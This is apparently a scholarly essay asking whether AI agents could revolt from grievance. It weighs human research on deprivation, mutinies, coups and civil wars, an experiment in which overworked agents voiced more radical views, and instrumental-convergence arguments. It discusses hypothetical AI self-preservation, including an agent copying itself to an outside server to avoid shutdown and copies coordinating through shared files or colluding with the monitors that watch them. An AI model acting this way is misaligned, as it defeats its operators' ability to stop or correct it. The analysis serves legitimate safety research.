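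The correlation between deprivation and collective behaviour is stronger in studies that measure deprivation better. Pettigrew reports an average correlation of only 0.065 in the nine weakest tests and 0.234 in the 18 best. The higher figure would correspond to about 62 protesters per 100 deprived people and 38 per 100 others. The best tests used reliable measures, asked about feelings or unfairness as well as the size of the gap, and asked about the group's position instead of the individual's.

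Across all the outcomes Smith and colleagues examined, including health, prejudice and protest, measures that covered feelings or fairness predicted better than measures of the perceived gap alone (0.165 against 0.116). For collective behaviour, however, asking about feelings made no difference unless the researchers also asked about the group. In one survey of university staff, for example, those who were angry that their university paid its academics less than they deserved were more willing to protest, while those who were angry about their own salary reported more stress.

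Only nine of the research projects asked people directly whether they felt angry or resentful about the comparison, and in those, the feeling had an average correlation of 0.34 with the various outcomes measured. A separate meta-analysis of 65 studies of collective action found the same correlation for feelings of injustice that involved no comparison. Smith and her co-authors still want to keep the comparison, because it explains why people who seem well off can feel deprived and poor people can feel content. But a sense of injustice seems to predict who protests better than a comparison of who has what.

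Most of these studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether the grievance or the protest came first. Someone might join a march with a friend and learn there how badly the government has treated people like her. Even if the influence runs only from grievance to protest, it is too weak to support the claim that humans revolt solely because of grievance. Most people with grievances never revolt, largely because they lack the organization or the opportunity.

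### Runciman's conditions in a machine

Consider the agent that pays a firm's suppliers, and suppose it has worked for a year alongside a human clerk.

Lacking something matters only if the missing thing could make a difference to what the agent does. Access to the firm's files would qualify, as would being left running or having a memory that lasts from one session to the next. The agent also lacks a salary, weekends and a say in whether the firm replaces it, but a stapler lacks these too, so the lack alone is not enough.

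To compare itself with others, the agent must know what they have and regard them as being in a similar position. It can know what they have, since language models are trained on a vast amount of writing about working life and the agent can see the clerk's holiday requests in the firm's email. It is harder to say who its reference group would be. It might compare itself with the clerk, with the newer system due to replace it, or with its own past, if it has notes from a time when it had wider permissions. Another copy of the same program may be running at a firm that gives it better tools, but if the two copies count as one individual, neither can envy the other.

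Someone else could also make the comparison for the AI. EBSCO's *Relative deprivation theory* notes that leaders of some social movements dramatize the gap between their own group and a more dominant one. A user who spends an hour telling an agent that other agents are much better off would be doing much the same thing.

An agent that writes "I want a longer memory" gives little evidence that it wants one. The evidence would be stronger if the agent gave up something for it, such as computing speed, and made the same choice however the researchers worded the offer. Even then, the agent might want the memory only to help it pay suppliers.

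Runciman's last condition, feasibility, is probably the easiest to test. An agent that can read the firm's settings may find that its manager could widen its access with one click, and it might plan to ask for this. A salary would be less realistic for an agent without a bank account, although the agent might read proposals to pay AI systems and conclude that a salary was feasible.

A system could meet all four conditions without having what most people would call a grievance. For example, a scheduling program with two servers might detect that another program has six, seek more for itself, and calculate that a request would succeed. It would be relatively deprived of servers on Runciman's definition, even if it didn't regard the division as unfair and wasn't angry about it. If it started to obstruct its operators to get more servers, the instrumental model would explain why.

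To have a grievance, the AI would also have to judge that it deserves better, and that judgment would have to influence what it does. Language models can already discuss whether a clerk deserves equal pay for equal work, but it is unclear whether a model applies such a standard to itself and acts on it when doing so brings no advantage. People sometimes turn down money to punish someone who has offered them an unfair share. If an agent did this in a one-off deal, to the detriment of its assigned task and with no sign that it thought anyone was watching, the refusal would be hard to explain under the instrumental model but not under the grievance model. However, an agent that had learned to imitate an offended person might do the same, and the refusal would not show whether the agent felt any anger.

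### The servant who enjoys serving

Developers might try to prevent grievances by making an AI that likes its work. In *Against Willing Servitude*, the philosopher Bales (2024) imagines an extreme case, an AI that is about as intelligent as a person and has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake. It has wanted to serve people since it came into existence, and it wants nothing unrelated to that. Serving makes it happy. It never has to do anything immoral, and it is free to leave at any time, though it never will.

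The servant has no salary and no life of its own, and it can see that people have both. It could gain at least some independence by leaving. But it doesn't want any of this, so it doesn't meet Runciman's third condition. It therefore isn't relatively deprived, and it wouldn't be angry either. If developers could reliably build such an AI, they could rule out a revolt driven by grievance.

A milder version of this occurs in people. Pettigrew cites New Zealand research in which relative deprivation had less effect on the well-being and political activity of people who strongly believed their society was fair. Such people may recognize a disadvantage without regarding it as an injustice.

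Bales argues that making the servant would still wrong it by impairing its autonomy, its ability to govern itself. Everything the servant wants depends on what somebody else wants. For example, it vacuums because a human would like a clean room. Bales compares the servant to a wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Something seems wrong even though she is content, and she at least has some wishes of her own, unlike the servant.

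He also thinks it matters how someone came to have their desires. In a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is a relaxed one. Their dean hypnotizes Beth into sharing Ann's attitude to work. The two women now want much the same things, but it is natural to say that only Ann is governing herself. The makers of the willing servant likewise choose its desires for their own convenience and implant them so deeply that it can't give them up.

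The comparison with Beth is imperfect because the dean overrode aims she already had, whereas the servant never had any aims except those its makers gave it. Bales replies that makers can also fail to respect an agent when they create it, by designing it to want only to fulfil their wishes. His reply depends on the view that a person's autonomy depends on their history and relationships as well as their present state of mind, which he acknowledges is controversial.

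Bales argues that it is possible to wrong people without making them worse off. He is answering the argument someone might use to defend creating the servant, that nobody is worse off because it has a happy life and would otherwise not have existed. In one of his examples, a husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the restroom because he thinks she should eat something healthier. He may wrong her even if she enjoys the meal. In another, a couple have a child in order to sell it into slavery. Most people would condemn them even if the child's life turned out to be better than no life at all. Bales is less confident that these judgments carry over to machines, and worries that autonomy might matter only because of something peculiar to human psychology or culture.

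If Bales is right, someone can be wronged and not mind, like his servant. Someone can also feel wronged without having been, like an employee who is furious that a better-qualified colleague got the job. Evidence about being wronged is therefore weak evidence about feeling wronged, and vice versa. Whether an AI is cheerful or complains bitterly, it might or might not have a serious moral claim against its makers.

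The grievance model requires only that an AI feel wronged, or at least be in a state that affects its behaviour as that feeling affects people's. Whether people treat AI unjustly is a separate moral question. Saying that AI won't rebel because it loves its work doesn't answer that question or show that the AI is safe. A servant that wants only to serve still has a reason to avoid being switched off, as the supplier-paying agent does.

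Nobody knows how to build Bales's servant on purpose, and an AI that behaves like a willing servant may not be one.

### An experiment with overworked agents

In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and his colleagues Imas and Nguyen tested how working conditions affect what AI agents say about the system they work in. The experiment tests the ideas above unusually directly because it varied unequal pay separately from unpleasant work.

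The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and asked it to summarize a technical document according to strict rules. They ran 3,680 sessions with three models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They varied four factors and tested every combination.

| What varied | What the agents encountered |
|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with clear feedback, or five to six rounds of revision in which the manager rejected adequate work without explaining what was wrong |
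| Pay | Equal credits for all four workers, or unequal credits based on performance, based on a coin flip, or favouring a human-operated system |
| Manager | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be shut down and replaced |

Afterwards, each agent rated from 1 to 7 how much it agreed with political statements about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

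Repetitive, rejected work made all three models more likely to question the system's legitimacy. The largest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more favourable to redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality, and more inclined to say that AI companies should treat their models fairly. The other two models showed no such differences. In the tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words most typical of the agents that had done the repetitive work.

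The shifts were small, about 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. But the effect size, which divides the shift by the normal spread of the answers, reached 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which psychologists usually call medium to large. The effect size can be this large despite the small shift because a model's answers vary little from one session to the next. If Sonnet's shift was 0.3 of a point, its answers typically varied by only about half a point. The change was fairly consistent, but it left the agents far from being revolutionaries.

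Neither unequal pay nor the manager's manner made a large difference. This is a problem for the view that AI resentment works like human resentment. An agent that loses credits on a coin flip is in nearly the same position as Stouffer's airman, with peers who have done better for no good reason. Paying a human-operated system more invites a comparison between groups, which in people is the kind of deprivation most closely tied to protest. Repeated rejection of an agent's work requires no comparison with anyone and is closer to plain frustration, or to anger at an unfair procedure.

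The result may have less interesting explanations, however. The credits may have been worthless to the agents, in which case Runciman's third condition, wanting the thing one lacks, failed and there was no deprivation to measure. The treatments also differed in strength. The agents that did the grinding work had up to six rejections in their context when they answered the survey, but they learned about the pay only after finishing the task. Because a language model's answers depend on the text it has just processed, the work may have had more effect than the pay simply because it took up more of that text. A fairer test would pay agents in something they had already given up other things to get, and would repeat the unfair division in every round.

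In a follow-up with 320 sessions, the researchers asked agents to write notes for their future selves. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always discussed the working conditions. New agents then read them and did the pleasant version of the job. On average, those with notes from overworked predecessors still expressed more radical attitudes, much as people can resent a wrong done to their grandparents. This was a smaller experiment, and the researchers call it preliminary.

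Hall and his colleagues don't claim that the agents were conscious or had human attitudes. Hall told Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, that the overworked agents had adopted the persona of a typical Reddit user who is sceptical of American capitalism. This explanation fits the imitation model. Some agents also recognized in their writing that they were in a study, and an agent that recognizes an experiment about bad management may give the answers the experiment seems to call for.

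The treatments were also mild, as the researchers point out, and harsher or longer ones might have had larger effects. The bigger limitation is that the experiment measured only what the agents wrote, and people complain about work far more often than they sabotage it. Hall told Gilson that he wants to connect the attitudes to behaviour, and gave the example of an agent that summarizes the news each day. If overwork makes it more Marxist, the next question is whether its summaries change.

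## Mobilization and opportunity: when people rise or seize power

Grievance predicts protest only weakly, so other factors must also affect who revolts. Step 2 of the argument, that humans revolt because of grievance, is also ambiguous. It could mean that grievance is enough to start a revolt, that no revolt happens without it, or that it explains why people revolt in some places and not others. Since the 1960s, many social scientists have argued that organization and opportunity matter more than grievance. The people who stage coups are often better off than almost anyone else in the country, which is another reason to doubt step 2.

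### The free-rider problem

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. A successful revolt frees everyone in the group, including those who stayed out of it, but mainly those who took part risk punishment if it fails. Each person does best by leaving the fighting to others, and if they all reason like this, nobody fights. Let $B$ be what success is worth to one person, $C$ the expected cost to that person of joining, and $\Delta p$ the amount by which joining raises the chance of success. Someone who cares only about their own interests joins if

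$$\Delta p \times B > C$$

Suppose freedom is worth 1,000 to a prisoner. In a prison with 300 inmates, one more rebel might raise a revolt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, which makes joining worth 1. If the guards become so cruel that freedom is worth 2,000, joining is still worth only 2. In a prison with five inmates, one more rebel might add 10 percentage points, which would make joining worth 100 even under the milder guards. On this reasoning, the size of the group can matter much more than how badly the guards treat the prisoners.

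A revolt also needs someone to start it. In *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion*, Leeson distinguishes this "first-mover problem" from the problem of getting enough people to take part. Authorities tend to punish ringleaders most severely, so a group with plenty of willing followers may still have no leader.

Olson's calculation leaves out people who fight from loyalty or duty, or because they are too angry to care whether fighting helps. Someone who wants to hit back finds it rewarding to take part, and can't get that reward by leaving the fight to others. Resentment might therefore help a group overcome the free-rider problem, even if it does little to change the value of success.

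### Resources and opportunity

In 1977 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that discontent explains less about protest movements than money, staff, members' time and the support of sympathetic outsiders do. They thought nearly every society has enough unhappy people for a movement and that skilled organizers can stir up more discontent if they need it, but far fewer societies have people who can pay for expenses such as an office and bail.

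If discontent is everywhere, it can't explain why people revolt in one place and not in another, but it may still be necessary for revolt. Similarly, oxygen can't explain why one house burned down and its neighbour did not, because both houses contained it, but no house burns without it.

The sociologist Doug McAdam gave discontented people themselves a larger role. In *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982), he traced the American civil rights movement partly to new opportunities. The southern cotton economy declined, which weakened the interests that had kept Black workers subordinate, and many Black Americans moved to northern states where their votes could swing elections. Black churches and colleges, and branches of the civil rights organization NAACP, supplied members and leaders. People also came to believe that segregation was unjust and that they could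 end it, a change McAdam called "cognitive liberation". Segregation had been at least as harsh in 1930 as in 1955, when the Montgomery bus boycott began, so its harshness doesn't explain the timing. McAdam's explanation still includes a sense of injustice, but only together with organization and a reasonable hope of success.

### A hundred people in a square

Knowing exactly how angry each person in a crowd is might not be enough to predict a riot. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join. The threshold reflects everything the person might gain or lose by joining, so someone furious but fearful could have the same threshold as someone mildly annoyed but reckless.

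A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot ends with one person because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

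To generalize this, let $F(x)$ be the share of the crowd with a threshold of $x$ or less, and $r(t)$ the share that has joined by time $t$. Then

$$r(t+1) = F(r(t))$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. In the altered crowd this happens at 1%, because only one person in 100 has a threshold of 1% or less. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped spread of thresholds around an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, is 12.2, about six people riot. When it is slightly larger, nearly everyone does.

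A crowd that is more eager to act may still do nothing. *Threshold Models Revised* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group whose members badly want to act together but wait in frustration for someone else to throw the first rock. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, meaning each will act only after one other person has, nobody acts.

Granovetter joked that newspapers would report his first crowd as radicals and his second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker. He did not try to explain the thresholds, so grievance could still lower them in his model. But the model implies that whether a crowd riots is poor evidence of how content or angry most of its members were beforehand.

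### Revolts on slave ships

Grievance alone is not enough to cause a revolt. Captives on Atlantic slave ships had extreme grievances, yet even on the highest estimate, about nine voyages in ten had no revolt. *The Costs of Coercion* (Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson, 2001) estimated that some form of insurrection took place on 8% to 10% of voyages. PsyPost's *Collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts on America-bound slave ships* gives a figure of only about 2%. Missing records may explain part of the difference. The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery* describes data on more than 27,000 voyages with 392 known shipboard revolts, or about 1.5%, but Richardson, allowing for gaps in the records, thought that as many as 10% of ships in the eighteenth century might have had one.

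Since all the captives had a terrible grievance, other circumstances must explain much of why captives revolted on some voyages and not others. Almost two-thirds of revolts occurred while the ship was still in African waters. Revolts were also more likely on less crowded ships and on ships with women and children aboard. According to Behrendt and his co-authors, European crews thought women were docile, restrained them less and often kept them near the weapons. Jones (2022) reports in *Into the Depths* that the historian Rebecca Hall also found more revolts on ships with more women.

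*Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?* (Marcum and Skarbek, 2014) explains a similar pattern by the free-rider problem. Captives died in nearly every revolt, and crews tortured and killed conspirators, but a successful revolt would benefit every captive, including those who took no part. In records of 5,946 voyages between 1750 and 1775, Marcum and Skarbek found that revolts were more common on ships with fewer captives and fewer men. In a small group, each person contributes more and the others can see who is holding back. A common language also helped, and captains bought people from different regions to make conspiracy harder. The two explanations for the women's role are compatible, because a ship with fewer men would usually have had both fewer people in chains and fewer potential fighters to coordinate.

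Revolt rates varied greatly by region. People from Upper Guinea made up about 10% of all captives but accounted for 40% of revolts, while people from the Congo basin and Angola made up nearly half of all captives and accounted for 10%. Upper Guinea therefore had almost twenty times as many revolts per captive. Marcum and Skarbek think that such regional causes mattered less than the ability to act together. Richardson suggested that in Senegambia, the northern part of Upper Guinea, the slave trade helped to break down political order, and that dealers may have begun to sell household slaves whom custom had protected. If so, some of the most rebellious captives had lost a protection they had counted on, and grievance may explain part of the variation in revolts.

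Few revolts on slave ships ended with a return to Africa, but even failed ones helped reduce the slave trade. Traders responded by hiring more crew, which made voyages more expensive. Richardson estimated that the resulting fall in the trade spared about a million people from being shipped to America.

### Mutiny in the Royal Navy

The best evidence that grievance matters also comes from ships. *Grievances and the Genesis of Rebellion* (Hechter, Pfaff and Underwood, 2015) compares 62 mutinies in Britain's Royal Navy between 1740 and 1820 with 179 randomly chosen years of service on ships without a mutiny. It counts a mutiny only if the crew seized the ship or stopped its work. Earlier studies had looked only at ships where sailors mutinied, so they couldn't show whether other crews had the same complaints. The 2015 study uses captains' logs and crew lists to establish how often officers flogged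 the men, how many men were sick, and what else had happened aboard in the preceding year.

They distinguished two kinds of grievance. A structural grievance comes with a person's position, as low pay did for sailors. An incidental grievance comes from an event that people in that position don't expect, such as an epidemic or a collision. Their estimates are converted below into odds (the chance of a mutiny divided by the chance of none).

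| Condition on the ship | Estimated effect on the odds of mutiny |
|---|---|
| 10 more men sick in every 100 | Multiplied by about 8 |
| Reduced rations | Multiplied by about 7 |
| Last year of a war, when discharge and back pay were often late | Multiplied by about 6 |
| Dangerous accident at sea | Multiplied by about 5 |
| Real wages higher by 34 pence a month, about a tenth | Multiplied by about 0.6 |
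| More men forced into service, crowding, or service abroad | No clear effect |
| More marines aboard | No clear effect |

With only 62 mutinies, the estimates are imprecise. The true figure for reduced rations, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28. But all four incidental grievances increased the odds of mutiny. The navy's practice of seizing men and forcing them to serve, which looks like the worst injustice, made no clear difference. Hechter and colleagues think sailors put up with hardships they regarded as their lot.

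Data on flogging support this interpretation. More flogging was associated with slightly less mutiny up to about three lashes per man a year, but with more mutiny above about seven, and the effect grew with each further lash. Sailors accepted the punishment of real troublemakers but objected when a captain flogged people for trivial offenses. The evidence for this reversal weakened when the researchers filled in missing punishment records with statistical estimates.

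Opportunity explains these mutinies less well than one might expect. Marines, the soldiers who guarded the officers, did not noticeably deter mutiny. The odds of mutiny were about six times as high on ships in a fleet as on ships sailing alone, and about 65% of the mutinies took place in harbours and anchorages, where the navy could easily retaliate. In 45 of the 62 cases, the mutineers acted more like armed strikers than people trying to escape, and they wanted senior officers nearby to negotiate with. Mutineers won at least one of their demands about half the time, but in more than two-thirds of cases the navy hanged or severely flogged some of them.

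Sailors still had to organize. They swore illegal oaths, which made it dangerous to back out, since the navy could hang a man just for swearing one. A petty officer on the *Ferret* explained that without an oath "we would not be able to stick to one another". Sailors also signed their letters of complaint in a circle, a "round robin", so that nobody appeared to have signed first. More than half of the mutinies involved oaths or protest letters.

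It is less clear that resentment moved the sailors. Sickness, hunger and accidents are dangerous as well as unfair. A sailor who bore his captain no ill will, but expected to die of yellow fever if the ship stayed at sea, would also have had a reason to stop it. The statistics can't separate the two motives because they measure conditions on the ship, not feelings. The sailors' letters do suggest resentment. In them, sailors complained of "ill-usage", meaning treatment that broke the customs of the sea, and the crew of the *Impeteux* protested that their captain was hardly more humane to the sick than to the healthy. But men writing to an admiral had good reason to present their case as one of injustice.

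William Bligh, whose crew on the *Bounty* carried out the most famous mutiny of the period, denied that his men had any grievance. He blamed the attractions of Tahiti and his lack of marines. Hechter and colleagues note that this explanation, which excused his own conduct, resembles theories that explain revolt by incentives and opportunity rather than grievance.

### Coups

Officers who stage a coup, unlike captives and sailors who rise against people with power over them, already have considerable power and want to keep it or gain more. Napoleon was the most celebrated general in France when he overthrew its government in 1799. In October 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the head of the army, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was flying home from Sri Lanka. Within hours, troops seized the airport and the state television station and arrested Sharif. Musharraf may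 well have resented the dismissal, but a general who felt no resentment and only wanted to keep his post would have had a reason to do the same.

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. A small force can succeed because it doesn't have to defeat the rest of the army. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argued that most officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting one another. Plotters therefore seize a broadcasting station and announce that they have already won. In Granovetter's terms, they persuade people with high thresholds that everyone else has joined, so a coup can succeed even if hardly anyone in the army wanted it.

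Many plotters do have grievances, such as a missed promotion or a cut in the army's budget. Someone could also defend step 2 by counting frustrated ambition as a grievance, but that would weaken step 3, which holds that AI systems have no grievances. A grievance would then only require wanting something that someone else controls, and a machine might meet that definition without feeling anything.

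### Civil war where it is feasible

A civil war takes far more money and organization than a coup. *Beyond greed and grievance* (Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner, 2009) compares the costs of a rebel army with those of a political party. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, spent an estimated $200 million to $350 million a year, at least a fifth of the economic output of the region they controlled. Britain's Conservative Party spent about $50 million, or 0.002% of Britain's output. Most groups that oppose a government could never afford to fight it, whatever it had done to them. The paper therefore proposes that where a rebellion is financially and militarily feasible, it will occur. It argues that whether the rebels want justice, loot or a religious state depends on who organizes first.

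A study of 71 civil wars that began between 1965 and 2004 tested whether opportunity helps explain when people rebel. A country with average characteristics had a 4.6% risk of a civil war starting in any five-year period. In France's former African colonies, where French troops protected the government until the late 1990s, the risk was 2.6%, compared with the 8.2% that their other characteristics would have predicted. Mountains, where rebels can hide, roughly doubled the estimated risk in Nepal.

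They showed the combined effect by comparing two hypothetical countries that were average in every other respect. The first had French protection, no mountains and half the usual proportion of young men, and its risk of civil war was 0.6%. The second had no protection, mountains like Nepal's and twice the usual proportion of young men, and its risk was 32.9%. Inequality and political rights, which one would expect to matter if grievance caused civil wars, had no significant effect.

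Even the second country would usually go five years without a civil war, so "will occur" is too strong. The effects of mountains and young men also fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and Collier and colleagues concede that both might reflect motive, since mountain regions may be unusually poor and older people may exploit the young. They could think of no similar explanation for the effect of French protection, which makes it their best evidence.

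Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, objected that such studies measure the wrong inequality. Two countries can have the same gap between rich and poor individuals even if one has rich and poor people in every ethnic group and the other has a rich group and a poor group. Inequality gives people a reason to rebel as a group only in the second country. They combined global maps of ethnic settlement and wealth and found that, in very unequal societies, both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups with wealth near the national average. Political inequality between groups also increased the risk of conflict. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014), in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, likewise argued that the usual indicators miss important forms of exclusion.

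The finding makes grievance hard to dismiss, but Cederman and his co-authors didn't measure it directly. They assumed that people compare their group with others and resent the difference. A rich group may resent subsidizing everyone else, but it can also afford more weapons, so its wars fit the feasibility thesis as well. Wars fought by poor groups fit that thesis less easily, although their recruits give up less income by leaving their jobs to fight.

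### Slave, mutineer or officer

An AI agent resembles a slave in that it belongs to someone, works without pay and can't resign. These similarities matter to how people should treat it, but they are less useful for judging whether it could revolt, which depends more on what it has access to. Slave-ship crews chained their captives, tried to keep weapons away from them and needed little from them during the voyage. A firm wants its agent to do work, so it gives the agent passwords and permissions.

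The mutineer is a closer match because the navy depended on sailors to run its ships, which gave them leverage. An agent that refused to pay suppliers until the firm promised to keep it running would be attempting much the same thing. But a mutineer has to reveal himself, and he needs an authority that might keep its promises. An agent that expects its operator to replace it as soon as it complains has little to gain from a strike.

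The best human comparison for an AI agent with wide access and a goal its operators might obstruct is an officer who stages a coup. The government trusts him with troops, and he obeys orders until the coup begins. He may have no complaint about his treatment. The danger he poses depends largely on his position, since a tank commander in the capital can do things that an equally ambitious one at a remote border post can't. Likewise, an agent with access to a firm's payments is more dangerous than the same agent would be if it only summarized news.

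This comparison has limits. After a coup, the officer needs clerks and police who will follow his orders. An AI that gained control of a government's computers would also depend on people to run the power stations, unless machines could run them. Coups show how someone in a trusted position can seize power, but they give no reason to think an AI would want to.

### Many copies of one model

Developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which no human conspiracy can match. The copies might also find it easier to communicate than sailors did, because they can leave notes in shared files instead of having to talk out of their officers' hearing. Some test agents did work together in 2026. But an operator can record every message that agents send through its systems, which a captain couldn't do with conversations below deck. The operator would still need someone to read all the messages.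 If it gave that job to another copy of the same model, that copy might side with the agents it was monitoring, just as marines recruited from the crew might side with mutineers.

Identical copies of an AI might not need to communicate to act together if each can predict what the others will do by working out what it would do in their place. In Granovetter's model, copies in the same situation all have the same threshold, so either they all act at once or none does. In practice they would read different emails and do different jobs, so their thresholds would vary. A copy in an unusual situation might then act first and lead the others to follow.

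Whether copies have the same aims depends on what their goals refer to. Two brothers who both want to be king may kill each other over it, and two copies that each want their own firm's suppliers paid first could also be rivals. But if all the copies want the same state of the world, and don't care which of them brings it about, the free-rider problem largely disappears. In Olson's inequality, $B$ becomes the value of success to the shared goal, and $C$ becomes only the damage to that goal if one copy is lost, which may be close to zero when thousands of others are still running.

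Punishment would also work differently. Deleting one copy would do little to deter others that don't mind losing it. A developer could instead withdraw or retrain the whole model, which no captain could do to a crew. That threat is much stronger, but carrying it out would also punish copies that took no part. Hechter and colleagues observe that when authorities retaliate indiscriminately, staying out of a revolt no longer keeps anyone safe. A copy that expected collective punishment might therefore join the revolt, or it might report the conspirators early in the hope that the developer would spare the rest.

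Fear of death kept many captives and sailors from revolting, and an AI may not have it. Without that fear, an AI would risk less by resisting, but it could also have one less reason to resist. Unlike slaveholders and captains, operators can copy a suspect agent, put the copies in a thousand slightly different situations and see what each one does. This helps only if the agent can't tell that it is in a test.

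### How far step 2 holds

Step 2 has some support as a claim about people under someone else's command. They were more likely to revolt when those in charge failed them in ways they hadn't learned to expect, if they could organize. Resentment is hard to separate from fear in the naval evidence, however. Step 2 fails as a general account of why humans rise or seize power. Most captives with an overwhelming grievance never got the chance to revolt or couldn't coordinate a revolt, and a military leader can take over a country without having suffered any wrong. A critic could restrict step 2 to revolts from below, but it would then leave out everyone who takes power from a position of trust.

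## Instrumental convergence: reasons to resist without a grievance

An AI could have a reason to resist control even if it felt nothing and had no interest in power for its own sake. It would only need a goal that people might stop it from reaching. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and later reduced it to a sentence about chess in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is switched off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to his friends, but that adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

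In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a general thesis he called instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their final goals unchanged and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

### Five premises

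As applied to resistance, the argument needs five premises.

1. The AI pursues goals over time.
2. If people stop or alter the AI, it is less likely to reach those goals.
3. The AI understands this.
4. The AI can do something to prevent it.
5. Nothing else the AI values outweighs doing so.

An AI that meets all five conditions, and acts on its reasons, will resist. The agent that pays a firm's suppliers might meet them as follows. It is trying to get invoices paid on time for as long as the firm has suppliers. It can't pay invoices after the firm shuts it down. It has read the manager's email and worked out what the shutdown means. It has a password for an outside server. It either has no objection to copying itself or objects to that less than to late payments.

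None of the five premises involves suffering, status or injustice. The agent doesn't have to compare itself with the human clerk or think it deserves to keep running. The premises would still be true if the manager apologized for the shutdown and the agent considered the decision fair. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the resulting conflict as adversarial because the AI is trying to do something that people don't want it to succeed at. Two families bidding for the same house are adversaries in this sense, even if neither has wronged the other.

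The premises don't include a survival instinct either. Bostrom notes that people usually value their own survival for its own sake, but an AI might not and still have an instrumental reason to survive. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. Hardly anyone has a drive to file a tax return, yet people with very different aims file one because trouble with the tax office would interfere with most of those aims. An AI agent could copy itself to another server for the same kind of reason. So even if Zador and LeCun are right that AI has not inherited an instinct for self-preservation, the argument is unaffected.

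Premises 3 and 4 are mostly about capability. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons, but an agent that can read an email about its own shutdown doesn't need exceptional intelligence to see the consequences. Operators have more influence over what an agent can do than over what it recognizes. An agent without access to an outside server can't copy itself to one, however well it understands the email. The main disputes are about the other three premises.

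### When being stopped or altered matters

Shutdown threatens only some goals. Omohundro's robot has the goal of playing chess itself, but a robot whose goal was only for good chess to be played would have no reason to object to being replaced by a stronger player.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends premise 2 for goals that require the agent to keep running for some period. Shutting the agent down early makes success less likely as a matter of logic, so the argument doesn't depend on guesses about how common various goals will be among AI systems. The argument is correct, but it doesn't cover goals that a successor could serve equally well. The paper also concedes that it establishes only the direction of an incentive, not its strength, which isn't enough to predict what an AI will do.

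Being altered can be worse for an agent's goal than being stopped. Bostrom points out that software can exist in many copies, so an agent may have little reason to protect any one of them. But if the firm ran short of cash and retrained its agent to pay every supplier 60 days late, the agent would keep running and work against what it now wants. Bostrom allows that an agent might still choose to change its own goals, for example to become a more trustworthy partner if others could see what its goals were.

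Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to preserve those goals. Someone who stops wanting to be a doctor isn't irrational for skipping the medical school entrance exam, and an AI that has dropped a goal likewise isn't irrational for no longer pursuing it. The argument is more persuasive about an AI that changes its own mind than about one that people are going to retrain. Before the retraining, the agent still wants suppliers paid on time, and allowing the retraining is a poor way to achieve that.

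Nate Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's thesis relies on the idea that survival and resources promote an agent's goals, so it needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin argues that neither accounts based on making the goal more probable nor accounts based on fit support the alarming version of the thesis. Defenders might avoid the problem by using standard decision theory, as most of the formal work on the subject does, to compare how much an agent can expect to achieve under each option.

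### The off-switch game

An AI might leave its off switch alone if it wanted to do what was best for people but wasn't sure what that was. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this combination would be enough. In the game, a robot that has thought of an action can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or presses the off switch.

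Suppose the robot assigns a 0.6 probability to the action being worth +10 to people and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human never makes a mistake, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad. The robot then does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it thought the action was probably good.

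Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. The human allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$$

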